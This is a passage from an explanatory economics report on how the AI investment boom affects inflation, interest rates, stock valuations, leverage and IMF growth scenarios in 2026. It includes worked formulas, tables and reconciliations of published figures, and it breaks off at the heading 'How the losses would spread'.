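AI can also make goods and services cheaper to produce. Economists track this through unit labour costs, the wages a firm pays for each unit of output:

growth in unit labour costs ≈ wage growth − productivity growth

If wages rise by 4% and productivity by 1.5%, the labour cost of each unit rises by about 2.5%. If AI lifts productivity growth to 2.5%, that cost rises by only about 1.5%. An insurer whose staff settle more claims per day can then raise premiums more slowly and still make the same profit, and competition pushes it to do so.

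AI's effect on inflation depends as much on wages as on productivity. If workers win raises that match their extra output, unit labour costs rise as fast as before, and AI raises living standards without lowering inflation. Even if wages lag behind productivity, inflation falls only temporarily, because a central bank with a 2% target would eventually cut interest rates to bring it back up. The lasting benefit is faster growth at the same rate of inflation.

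Through its effect on the output gap, AI raises inflation as long as it adds more to demand than to potential output, and lowers it once the addition to potential output is larger. The following example uses invented numbers and k = 0.2.

| Year of the boom | Extra demand (% of GDP) | Extra potential output (%) | Effect on output gap | Effect on inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.16 points |
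| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −0.20 points |

The extra demand comes first because construction starts long before firms have learned to use AI well. *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) compares AI to electricity because AI's potential lies in reshaping whole production processes rather than in any single application. The value of k and the size of the gains affect how much inflation changes, but the timing of the gains determines whether inflation rises or falls in a given year.

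### Why people may spend before the gains arrive

Expectations can widen the gap between demand and supply in the early years. In Lane's starting model, AI raises productivity permanently, and households and firms understand this at once. A nurse who knows she will earn 10% more in five years can borrow to buy a better car now. If millions of people do the same, demand rises before the economy can produce more, and inflation goes up.

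In the model, people know how large the gains will be, how long they will last and who will get them. Lane calls this "hardly realistic" and gives several reasons to expect less early spending. In models with habit formation, people judge their consumption against what they are used to, so they raise it slowly. In models of precautionary saving, people with uncertain incomes save more, as a translator who fears for his job might. Lane finds it more plausible that households learn about AI's effects as they happen and adjust their spending gradually, which would make the early burst of inflation much weaker.

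The effect on inflation also depends on who receives the income. If AI makes workers more productive, wages rise and households spend much of the increase. But AI could instead mainly benefit the owners of capital, who tend to be richer and save more of what they earn. Demand would then spread less widely through the economy, which would also hold inflation down.

Businesses and shareholders appear to have acted on expected gains sooner than wage earners. In February 2026 Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that excitement about AI's potential was already driving the construction of data centres. Lane's reasons for caution apply mostly to households that live on wages. They give little reason to expect less inflation from companies that order servers years before they know how much revenue the servers will bring in.

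The effect on inflation also depends on where AI production takes place. If it stays in the United States, China and the Asian supply chain, investment and energy demand in Europe will rise only modestly, but Europe will still pay more for commodities and chips. If European firms adopt AI widely and need local data centres to do so, the euro area will face more of the demand pressure itself.

### AI and the neutral rate

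The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Central banks cannot observe it, but they need an estimate to judge whether their policy rate is holding inflation down. If the policy rate is 4% and expected inflation is 2%, the inflation-adjusted rate is about 2%. That rate restrains spending if the neutral rate is 1%, but stimulates it if the neutral rate is 3%.

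Optimism about AI raises the neutral rate because firms want to borrow more and households want to save less, but anxiety lowers it if people save more in case they lose their jobs. Lane concludes that the net effect is uncertain. The IMF thought in 2025 that the investment boom and spending from stock market gains could raise the neutral rate.

How long a rise would last depends on the kind of gain AI brings. In standard growth models:

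neutral rate = impatience + s × growth in consumption per person

Impatience is the return people require for delaying consumption even if their incomes do not grow. The factor s measures how strongly they want to even out their consumption over time. If s is 1 and AI raises growth in consumption per person from 1.5% to 2.5% a year, the neutral rate rises by one percentage point, and it falls when growth slows again.

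Lane distinguishes two paths. If AI spreads as most earlier technologies did, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, productivity will end up higher but grow no faster than before, and the neutral rate will eventually return to its old level. If AI speeds up innovation itself, productivity growth and the neutral rate will both stay higher.

Lane also describes a model by Ricardo Caballero of MIT in which optimism can be self-fulfilling for a while. Confident investors finance a surge of investment, which keeps interest rates high until capital becomes plentiful. Rates then fall sharply because most income goes to capital owners who save a lot. A loss of confidence can end the process early, and the crash is also self-fulfilling because it removes the financing that made the investment profitable. The neutral rate could therefore fall whether the boom succeeds or fails.

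Europe's neutral rate could fall while the American one rises, if investors move their money to the United States and China. European firms could license foreign AI and earn good incomes from it while investing little at home.

A change in the neutral rate also changes how much an unchanged policy rate restrains spending. Isabel Schnabel, another member of the ECB's Executive Board, argued in March that AI could in the long run raise both potential output and the neutral rate, and so let monetary policy ease on its own without reviving inflation, according to Crowdfund Insider's *European Central Bank (ECB) Executive Discusses Impact of Inflation Amid Supply Shocks*. If the neutral rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, an inflation-adjusted policy rate of 2% restrains spending half as much as before. An AI slowdown could lower the neutral rate and make an unchanged policy rate more restrictive.

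### Warsh's case and the objections to it

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in June 2026, has long argued that AI will hold inflation down. In a newspaper article in late 2025 he called it a "significant disinflationary force", as Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) recounts. If AI lets firms produce more with the same workers, fast growth is not a sign of overheating, and the Fed could cut interest rates. A central bank that treats such growth as a threat would reduce output and jobs for no benefit, and would make the data centres that are supposed to raise productivity more expensive to finance.

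Warsh also argued in November that AI might speed up the generation of ideas, which could keep growth well above its long-run average. In the most optimistic of his three scenarios, workers and owners of capital share the gains and the United States stays close to full employment, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In the other two, AI displaces workers or share prices fall. He presented all three as illustrations, not forecasts.

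His position had become more guarded over the year. FedScoop's *Fed chair says AI 'hasn't displaced workers' so far, has boosted productivity* (2026) reports that he told Congress in July that AI had already boosted productivity. But he had also said the AI revolution was in its "first or second inning", according to The Pulse of NH's *'Revolution': Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely 'big winner'* (2026), which suggests he thought most of the gains were still to come.

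By October Warsh accepted that AI spending was raising demand before it raised productivity, according to The Business Index's *Fed Chief Kevin Warsh Says the AI Boom Will Raise Prices* (2026). At the IMF's annual meetings that month, he warned that the path could be "very bumpy" and promised to contain inflation, as ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) reports. His November speech did not mention inflation.

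Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, objected in May that relying on future productivity to solve a present inflation problem would be risky. He saw great promise in AI, but thought a miscalculation would do too much harm. If the Fed keeps rates low because it expects productivity gains and they arrive five years late, prices will have risen too fast in the meantime, and workers and firms may come to expect high inflation to continue. Schnabel (2026) points to the 1970s, when high inflation forced central banks to tighten policy aggressively and unemployment surged. If the Fed instead waits for evidence and the gains come early, the economy loses some growth, but the Fed can cut rates within months.

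*Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) calls Warsh's view a long-run bet, made while AI is clearly adding to inflation. A harsher opinion article in May, MarketWatch's *Kevin Warsh Is Right About Fed Reform* (2026), supports his plans for the Fed but calls his answer to inflation a trap.

Jefferson's objection applies even if Warsh is right about productivity. Jefferson said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could make firms want to invest more, which would increase their demand for funding and raise interest rates even if inflation declined. Lane's model implies the same if AI speeds up innovation. Warsh's most optimistic argument for growth is therefore a weak argument for low interest rates, because it supports a cut only if falling inflation outweighs the rise in the neutral rate.

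### Macklem and Lane

Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said in September 2024, well before the Iran war, that in the short run AI "could boost demand more than it adds to supply" (Reuters, *Bank of Canada: AI could boost inflationary pressures in short-term*, 2024). He cited strong investment and the electricity that new data centres needed. His view allows for large gains later, and the price increases of 2026 fit it well.

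Macklem has also explained why central banks may find the turning point hard to spot. In a February 2026 speech, he said structural breaks look obvious only in hindsight. While they are happening, demand and supply also go through their usual ups and downs. Fast productivity growth in a single quarter could come from AI, or from firms making more use of staff they already had.

Michelle Alexopoulos, deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, said in May that there was evidence of small productivity gains from AI and that the bank had already included limited gains in its forecasts and its estimates of potential output. This approach lets the bank raise those estimates as evidence accumulates, without having to predict how large the gains will be.

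Lane takes a less definite position than Warsh or Macklem. He thinks AI's effect on inflation depends on how far people anticipate the gains, who receives them and where the investment takes place, and he recommends judging it from incoming data. This is sensible given how much the models' results differ, but it gives a central bank little help when it must decide before the data are clear.

### Evidence for demand now and supply later

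The clearest test is to compare the price and quantity of the same product. If AI were mainly a positive supply shock, more computers would sell at lower prices, as they did for years. In 2026 American companies bought far more computing equipment while computer prices rose, as happens when demand grows faster than supply. Tariffs and shipping costs may explain part of the increase, but they don't explain why memory became so expensive.

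Productivity statistics showed no clear sign of AI's effect by late 2026, but surveys of workers are more encouraging. Alexopoulos cites one by the jobs site Indeed, in which 57% of Canadians who used AI at work said it saved them one to two hours a day, and another 22% said three to five. If one worker in ten saved an hour and a half of an eight-hour day and turned all of it into output, the economy would produce nearly 2% more. But the workers estimated these savings themselves, and some spent the extra time on better work or on their private lives.

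Adoption was also still narrow. About 12% of Canadian businesses used AI in 2025, four times the share in 2022. The share was over 30% in finance and insurance but only 1.5% in hotels and restaurants. If AI is lowering costs, inflation should slow first in the industries that use it most, compared with their own past and with industries that hardly use it. Slower inflation in insurance but not in restaurants would support Warsh's view. A slowdown in both would more likely come from weaker demand or cheaper energy.

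Data on wages and saving would also help show whether AI is raising or lowering inflation. Productivity gains lower inflation only if unit labour costs grow more slowly, so strong productivity growth with equally strong wage growth would not help the Fed. If households were spending expected gains in advance, their saving rate would fall before their incomes rose, with the largest fall among people who own shares.

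The evidence from 2026 supports Macklem's view of the short run, which Warsh had largely accepted by October. It cannot refute Warsh's forecast for later years, because most firms had barely begun to use AI. A fall in AI investment would reduce demand at once, while the data centres already built would keep raising productivity as firms learned to use them. AI could then start to lower inflation sooner than if the boom continued, though the eventual productivity gains would probably be smaller with fewer new data centres.

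## Why AI valuations and debt were moving markets

Doubts about AI affect share prices long before they affect GDP, because investors can sell shares in seconds but companies need months to cut data-centre budgets. The price swings were large in autumn 2026 because small changes in expected growth have a big effect on the value of a fast-growing company, and because both AI companies and their shareholders had borrowed heavily.

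### How small doubts become large price changes

A share gives its owner a claim on part of a company's future profits. Its price depends on how large investors expect those profits to be, and on the return they require for waiting and taking the risk. In the simplest version:

price = earnings / (r − g)

Earnings are next year's profits, r is the yearly return investors require, and g is the rate at which they expect earnings to grow from then on. If r is 8% and g is 5%, the price is 33 times earnings. If investors cut their growth forecast to 4%, the price drops by a quarter, to 25 times earnings, even if the company is earning as much as before.

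| Company | Required return (r) | Expected growth (g) | Price as a multiple of earnings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 8% | 5% | 33 | |
| Fast-growing, lower growth | 8% | 4% | 25 | −25% |
| Fast-growing, higher required return | 9% | 5% | 25 | −25% |
| Slow-growing | 8% | 1% | 14.3 | |
| Slow-growing, lower growth | 8% | 0% | 12.5 | −12.5% |

Losing one point of growth lowers the fast-growing company's value twice as much, because the gap between its discount rate (r) and growth rate (g) was already narrow.

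The return investors require on shares starts from what they can earn on safe government bonds, so a rise in bond yields lowers share prices, just as a fall in expected growth does. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) make this connection for AI shares in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. Their article summarises the IMF's October *Global Financial Stability Report*, the staff's twice-yearly assessment of risks in the financial system.

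A delay in earnings growth lowers a share price much less than a permanent loss of growth does. If earnings stay flat for one year and then grow by 5% a year again, the price falls by just under 5%. When a company's shares fall 15% in a day, either investors fear something worse than a year's delay, or they want more compensation for risk, or some shareholders were forced to sell.

### The fall of 5 November 2026

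| Index | Change in points | Change | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −334.89 | −4.4% | 7,353.73 |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −1,833.06 | −3.4% | 51,523.06 |
| Nasdaq Composite (many technology companies) | −1,421.52 | −5.5% | 24,315.00 |

These closing figures come from AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). According to 施, all three indexes had their largest one-day fall since April 2025, when President Trump's tariff announcement shook markets. The Nasdaq closed 11.9% below its 6 October record. Traders call a fall of more than 10% from a peak a "correction".

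Shares in companies that supply data centres fell most. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost 9.3%, and its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) lost 17.3%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips over the internet, lost 9.8%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, lost 7.5%. Nvidia is so large that its fall lowered the S&P 500 more than any other company's.

Asian markets had fallen first. Gioino (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that South Korea's main index closed down 5.3% after trading halts, while Taiwan's fell 3.2% and Japan's Nikkei fell 1.8%. Gioino puts the loss in US market value at roughly $3 trillion by the afternoon.

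The VIX, which measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing, jumped 48% that morning, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026). But one strategist thought fear had not reached the extremes at which sell-offs have tended to end.

### Why investors sold

Most accounts of the fall in stocks begin with the midterm elections of 3 November. Compton's *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (2026) links the fall to the Democrats' victories and what they might mean for AI rules and data centres. Voters also passed most of the 41 local measures on slowing data-centre construction. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Fewer data centres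 would mean fewer orders for chips, turbines and cooling systems.

The timing fits this explanation poorly. Investors knew the election results on Wednesday, 4 November, and that day the S&P 500 rose by 1.6% and the Dow by 3%, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. But Vistra, which generates electricity, fell 14% that day, and Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres, fell 13%. Investors seem to have treated the election as a problem for a few suppliers on Wednesday and for the whole AI industry on Thursday. No election news in between explains the change, though Asian markets had sold off overnight and the chip companies Qualcomm and Arm fell sharply after weak results in the sector.

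Investors had also worried for months about whether AI would earn enough to justify its cost. One fund manager told Reuters that the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI". Borrowing had become more expensive since US interest rates rose in late summer, which hurt smaller companies most. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage did not show that the election was the only cause of the fall. The analysts 施 cites think the election triggered it and years of heavy AI investment made it possible. That seems right, because the same result had produced a rally a day earlier.

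AP suggests that investors were moving money out of shares and into something safer on 5 November. When investors buy bonds, bond prices rise and yields fall. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84% that day, even though oil rose by 3.9% and the economic news was fairly good, both of which would usually push yields up.

The ten-year yield had been above 5.30% in October. By the formula above, a drop of nearly half a point should have lifted share prices a lot. Share prices fell anyway, so investors must have lowered their growth forecasts or started to demand more compensation for risk. High interest rates had weakened AI companies, but they cannot have caused that day's fall in share prices, since rates were coming down.

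### Borrowed money and forced selling

Some investors sold on 5 November because they had to. The oldest mechanism for forced selling is the margin call. Suppose an investor buys shares worth 100 with 50 of her own money and a loan of 50 from her broker. Her equity, the value of the shares minus the loan, starts at 50% of their value, and the broker requires it to stay at or above 40%.

Share prices then fall by 20%. Her shares are worth 80 and she still owes 50, so her equity is 30, only 37.5% of the shares' value. The broker makes a margin call. She can pay 2 in cash, which cuts the loan to 48. If she has no cash, she must sell shares worth 5 and repay that much of the loan. She then has shares worth 75, a loan of 45 and equity of 40%.

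If prices fall by another 10%, her shares are worth 67.5, her equity is 22.5, and she has to sell 11.25. The second fall is half as large as the first but forces her to sell more than twice as much, because she had no equity above the minimum when it began. When thousands of investors are in her position, their sales push prices down further and lead to more margin calls.

With these numbers, the margin call comes once prices have fallen by 16.7%. The S&P 500's 4.4% drop would not have triggered it, but AMD's 17.3% drop would have. CoreWeave and Nebius, a similar company, had lost at least half their value since 6 October, which would have wiped out her equity.

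In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated, heavily leveraged AI positions, and margin calls, in which its lenders demanded more collateral, forced it to sell. Colliander (2026) writes in *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader* that the IMF uses the fund as an example in its October stability report. Margin calls probably added to the selling on 5 November too, but the best figures for that day are for a different kind of forced seller.

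Leveraged exchange-traded funds promise a multiple of the market's daily move. A fund with $100 of investors' money that promises double the daily return needs $200 of exposure to the market. If the market falls by 5%, its exposure falls to $190 and its investors' money to $90. It then needs only $180 of exposure, so it sells $10. A fund of the same size that promises triple the return has to sell $30. These funds sell because prices fell, not because a manager thinks shares are too expensive, and they usually sell near the end of the day.

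Morgan Stanley's derivatives team calculated that leveraged funds had to sell $57 billion of US shares on 5 November, the most since its data began in 2007, according to 金融界's *大摩复盘美股暴跌* (2026). The S&P 500 was down 3.8% in the early afternoon and 4.4% at the close, which is consistent with heavy late selling but does not prove it.

Hedge funds also cut their net leverage (bets on rising prices minus bets on falling ones, relative to their own capital) by 5%, the fifth-largest one-day drop since 2010. International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026) reports that individual investors' sales in the first 90 minutes were the second-largest since 2016, by Morgan Stanley's estimate, though they bought more than $100 million of shares in the last ten minutes.

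The hedge funds had been reducing risk since June, so they had less left to sell. AI shares were a smaller part of their portfolios than of the market as a whole, but still made up 32% of their total exposure. Morgan Stanley also saw signs that the selling was spreading to other shares.

Borrowing to buy shares had grown quickly before the fall. According to the IMF's October report, hedge funds' share positions and loans for buying shares rose from 10% of advanced economies' GDP in 2024 to around 15%. The proportion of leveraged funds invested in single companies rose from 16% to 28%, because small investors used the funds to make leveraged bets on AI.

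### Whether the volatility continued

Georgieva predicted on 6 November that markets would keep swinging, and they did in the weeks that followed. This was a safe forecast because large price moves tend to come in clusters.

By 16 November Nvidia had lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a month, according to 凤凰网. The article traces the start of the slide to a personal scandal involving the company's former chief executive, unrelated to demand for chips. On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Two days later the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell by 590 points to 26,517, or about 2.2%.

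Also on 19 November, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. They rose by 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press. Fortune magazine reported that they fell below $83 within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December. The fall was at least 14% from the first day's close. A newly listed company's shares often move a lot, so these swings are weaker evidence about the market as a whole than the fall in the Nasdaq-100.

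Georgieva commented on the swings twice more. On 16 November, at a summit of South-East Asian countries in the Philippines, she described the world economy as "standing on one leg", meaning AI (Magsaysay, 2026, *IMF: World economy ‘standing on one leg’ amid AI boom*). She thought the recent price moves had been orderly and were unlikely to endanger the world economy, but that some correction was necessary because investors' expectations exceeded what the technology could so far deliver.

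In an interview in Shenzhen on 19 November, Georgieva called enthusiasm for AI "way too high". She said the IMF did not see a major correction at that point but expected "perhaps a little bit more", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026). The Nasdaq had already gone through what traders call a correction two weeks earlier, so by "major" she evidently meant something larger.

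### Why debt makes a fall more dangerous

If a data-centre company worth 100 has no debt and loses 40% of its value, its shareholders bear the entire loss of 40. If the same company owes 70, its shareholders lose all of their 30 and its lenders lose the other 10. The damage can spread beyond AI if those lenders are banks or insurers.

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said that companies were paying for the AI boom mainly with equity, not loans, so a correction need not spread through the financial system. Companies have since borrowed much more, which is why the IMF became more worried over the year.

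The clearest evidence comes from investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Hyperscalers accounted for less than 1% of the investment-grade bonds that companies issued worldwide at the end of 2024, and about 9.5% in 2026 up to July. IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026) describes an article of 15 October in which Georgieva rounded the 2026 share to 10%.

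The hyperscalers are unlikely to go bankrupt because they have large cash reserves and profitable older businesses, such as advertising and online retail. But their free cash flow, the money left over after investment, is shrinking quickly, so they have to borrow more to keep expanding. Their bonds also compete with government bonds for the same buyers, which is one source of pressure on bond markets, according to *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026). If AI borrowing pushes yields up this way, investors will require higher returns, which lowers the value of AI shares.

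Smaller companies are at more risk. On 5 November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years reached a record high. A lower share price also hurts such a company directly. If its shares halve in value, it must sell twice as many to raise $1 billion for a new data centre, and lenders charge more because less equity protects their loans. It may then postpone the data centre, which makes the fall in its share price partly self-fulfilling, as in Caballero's model.

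### When suppliers finance their customers

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, and the laboratory spends the money on the chipmaker's processors. Economists call this circular financing. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of extra sales and also owns part of the laboratory. Both companies do well if the laboratory earns enough from its own customers, but otherwise the chipmaker loses the laboratory's next order and much of its investment at the same time.

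Hyperscalers make similar deals when they invest in AI laboratories that then rent computing power from them. These deals make sales a less reliable sign of demand, because part of the money came from the seller. They can still be sound, since a supplier often understands a young customer's business better than a bank does, and the laboratories do need the computers.

Vamvakidis and Wu describe a review of 14 such transactions since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity, the deals involved $650 billion of debt, and in exchange the companies receiving the money agreed to pay $1.4 trillion in the future for chips and services. Colliander says most of the equity came from hyperscalers and went to financially weaker AI companies.

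The equity and debt add up to $950 billion. Even if the AI companies spent all of it on their commitments, they would need another $450 billion from customers or new investors. They can find that money easily while confidence is high. If confidence falls, their suppliers' expected revenue falls too, and so does the value of the debt behind the deals. The IMF warned in its April 2026 stability report that a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment and hurt companies that relied on this kind of financing.

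Nvidia is central to several of the deals. *IMF-chefen varnar* (Stenlund, 2026) reports an estimate by UBS analyst Tim Arcuri that at least $50 billion could leave the system if Nvidia withdrew from its financing commitments. That is less than half of Nvidia's quarterly sales, but the companies that would lose the money have the fewest other sources of funding.

Georgieva put circular financing at slightly more than $1 trillion on 16 November, and at about $1 trillion, two-thirds of it debt, on 19 November. The IMF's October report does not give that total. It lists $300 billion in equity, $650 billion in debt and $1.4 trillion in payments promised by AI companies. EconoTimes points out that the sources do not reconcile these figures with hers. If her total covers only equity and debt, however, the gap is small, because the October figures for those two add up to $950 billion, 68% of it debt.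 She may have been rounding, or including deals made since the report. The $1.4 trillion should not be added to either total, because it is money the AI companies have promised to pay, not money they have received.

Georgieva did not consider the amount very large for the world economy, but she worried about how fast it was growing and about the shift from equity to debt.

### Who would bear the losses

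The first chapter of the October stability report is titled "Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities", according to the IMF's *Coming Soon* (2026). Vamvakidis made the same point at a press briefing, saying that "resilience is not safety".

IMF staff tested how the world's banks would cope with an AI-led market fall, higher energy prices and higher bond yields all at once. In the test, banks' core capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, fell by about 1.5 percentage points to around 11.5% of their risk-weighted assets. On average, banks would survive comfortably, but banks with 22% of global banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% in the previous year's test.

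The IMF worries more about other lenders. Pension funds and insurers have bought more assets that are hard to sell quickly, and they increasingly rely on the same few asset managers, so many of them might try to sell at once. Funds that lend directly to companies have promised to provide them with money on demand. In a crisis, many companies would ask for it at the same time, just as the funds were running short of cash.

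The Bank of England had pointed to some of the same risks in its July 2026 stability report, including growing leverage in stock markets and the large AI companies' bond sales. IMF staff recommend limiting leverage in AI investments and requiring banks to hold more capital against them. Whether central banks should also consider share prices when they set interest rates is a separate question.

### Whether AI shares were overvalued

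Georgieva thought expectations were too high, and critics quoted by AP called AI shares a bubble. Besides high prices, their case rests on AI companies' need to replace their processors often. If the chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than the accounts assume, true profits are lower than reported. Some of the sales also come from circular financing. The formula gives a price of 33 times earnings only if growth stays at 5% for a very long time, which few companies have managed.

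The main argument against an AI bubble is that core AI companies have so far been profitable, which the October stability report acknowledges has eased the pressure on valuations. Nvidia is the best example. On 5 November its shares were 2.6% lower than at the start of the year, while its revenue had roughly doubled in twelve months. Investors were therefore paying much less for each dollar of Nvidia's sales than they had in January, whereas in a bubble prices usually rise faster than the business grows. But Nvidia's profits come from its customers' spending, so they are weak evidence of whether those customers will earn a return.

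In January 2026 IMF staff compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom of 1995 to 2000, when investors bid up internet companies, many of which later failed. They estimated that US shares were overvalued by only about half as much as in the earlier boom. Market values had grown at a similar pace relative to the economy in both periods, but prices had risen less relative to earnings this time because earnings were stronger. Investment in information technology had also grown more gradually.

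The staff gave three reasons why a fall could still do a lot of damage. First, a small group of technology companies had driven most of the rise in share prices. Second, many important AI companies were unlisted, and their debts could cause trouble of a kind that the dot-com crash did not. Anthropic, a large company in that group, has since listed. Third, the stock market was worth 226% of US GDP, compared with 132% in 2001.

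The third reason largely cancels out the reassuring result. A 10% fall in share prices would have destroyed wealth worth 13% of GDP in 2001, and would destroy 23% now. If shares are half as overvalued as they were then and fall by half the percentage, the loss would still be about 86% as large relative to the economy. This comparison somewhat overstates the danger, because the dot-com crash had already shrunk the market by 2001. Still, a smaller percentage fall than in the dot-com crash could cut household spending by a similar amount. Spending could also fall outside the United States, because foreigners own far more American shares than they did a decade ago.

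## How large a slowdown the IMF has modelled

In October 2026 IMF staff estimated that a sharp pullback in AI investment could leave global GDP 1.1% and US GDP 1.8% below the staff's baseline by 2028, EconoTimes reports. To build a scenario like this, the staff change a few assumptions in their model and work out how output, prices and interest rates would respond.

Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the losses come on top of the moderation in AI demand that the baseline already assumes. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes the October upgrade to the baseline largely to AI investment, and notes that the 2026 forecast is about as high as the most optimistic scenario the IMF published in April.

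### Three ways the boom could go

In the optimistic scenario, as 凤凰网 describes it, companies across the economy adopt AI and become more productive. Output grows strongly, and inflation stays under control because supply keeps up with demand. Central banks would have little need to restrain demand, though interest rates could still rise gradually if faster growth raised the neutral rate.

In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) estimates that AI could add around half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. World output would then be about 1% higher after two years and 5% higher after ten. In January, the IMF put the gain at 0.1 to 0.8 points a year over the medium term, according to the South Korean news site fnnews (2026). If gains in that range lasted ten years, output would be between 1% and 8% higher. Rich countries would probably gain first,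 since Georgieva rates them as three times better equipped with digital infrastructure than low-income countries.

In the second scenario, AI also works as hoped, but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up with orders. Inflation and interest rates rise, growth weakens for a while, and the productivity gains come later. The memory shortage of 2026 looks like a small version of this. Electricity could be the next bottleneck. Georgieva cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, more than Japan uses today. Countries that buy hardware, import energy or have a lot of debt to refinance would probably suffer most, since chip exporters would at least earn more per chip.

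In the third scenario, the slowdown, investors lose confidence because AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn far less than investors had counted on. Investment falls in the United States, exports fall in Asia, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. This could happen even if the technology succeeds, since a laboratory could build an excellent model and still lose money on it because competitors charge less. Georgieva also lists cyberattacks and unsettling incidents involving the most advanced models as possible triggers.

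Weaker demand for chips, workers and electricity would lower inflation and interest rates in most countries. Americans would get less relief because a weaker dollar would make imports more expensive. If the dollar loses 10% against the Korean won, a phone whose price in won stays the same costs 11% more in dollars. The dollar would weaken because investors would be doubting American companies, and foreigners own a lot of those companies' shares. In the 2008 financial crisis, the dollar rose because frightened investors bought US government bonds. A weaker dollar would help countries that owe dollars or buy oil in them, but it would hurt Korean chipmakers, whose dollar sales would bring in fewer won.

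The third scenario could also come before the first. At the Bangkok meetings, Georgieva said that some turbulence was unavoidable even if AI eventually delivered, because people tend to expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. Many internet companies failed after 2000, but people went on to do much of their shopping online.

These scenarios are separate from those in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note by Karim Barhoumi and colleagues on a scenario-planning exercise. The IMF published the note as its authors' own views.

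### Reconciling the published figures

News reports in October and November gave three different figures for the global loss. 凤凰网 reported a fall of up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028 growth, and AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) reported that GDP would be 0.4% lower by 2028. The IMF had used a different figure in January.

| Source | Measure | Loss compared with baseline |
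|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | Level of global GDP by 2028 | 1.1% |
| EconoTimes | Level of US GDP by 2028 | 1.8% |
| 凤凰网 | Global growth rate in 2028 | Up to 1.3 points |
| AFP | Level of global GDP by 2028 | 0.4% |
| IMF, January 2026 | Global growth rate | 0.4 points |

Some of these figures describe the level of GDP and others its growth rate. A level figure shows how far GDP is below what it would have been, including losses from earlier years, while a growth figure covers a single year. The baseline in the table below is the IMF's forecast of 3.4% world growth in 2027, with the same rate assumed for 2028. In every other row, GDP in 2028 is 1.1% below the baseline.

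| Path | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 | GDP in 2028 compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.4% | 3.4% | |
| Loss spread over two years | 2.8% | 2.8% | −1.1% |
| Entire loss in 2028 | 3.4% | 2.3% | −1.1% |
| Growth 1.3 points lower in 2028 | 3.6% | 2.1% | −1.1% |

For 1.1% and 1.3 points to both be right about the same scenario, GDP would have to be slightly above the baseline in 2027, as in the last row, perhaps because the boom was stronger before it ended. If growth were already weaker in 2027, losing another 1.3 points in 2028 would leave GDP more than 1.3% below the baseline. The "up to" may instead refer to a harsher version of the scenario, or a journalist may have mistaken a change in the level of GDP for a change in its growth rate. One reason to prefer the 1.1% is that the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* charts the effects of its scenarios on the level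 of GDP, in a box on the risks around the baseline.

AFP's 0.4% is also a level, so the same explanation doesn't apply. AFP links it to a decline in AI investment, while EconoTimes describes a sharp pullback that also lowers asset prices. The smaller figure most likely reflects a milder or narrower shock, though this is an inference from the wording of two news reports. Losses of 1.1% for the world and 1.8% for the United States are therefore the best guide to a serious AI downturn.

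Neither number implies a deep recession. If the US loss built up evenly over 2027 and 2028, the economy would grow by about 1.4% a year instead of 2.3%. If it all came in one year, growth that year would be about 0.5%, and GDP could easily shrink for a quarter or two.

Most of the loss would fall outside the United States. The IMF values each country's output at common prices, which makes the United States about 15% of the world economy. A 1.8% US loss would therefore account for about 0.3 percentage points of the 1.1% global loss. The rest of the world would have to lose about 1% of its GDP to account for the other 0.8 points.

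### How the losses would spread

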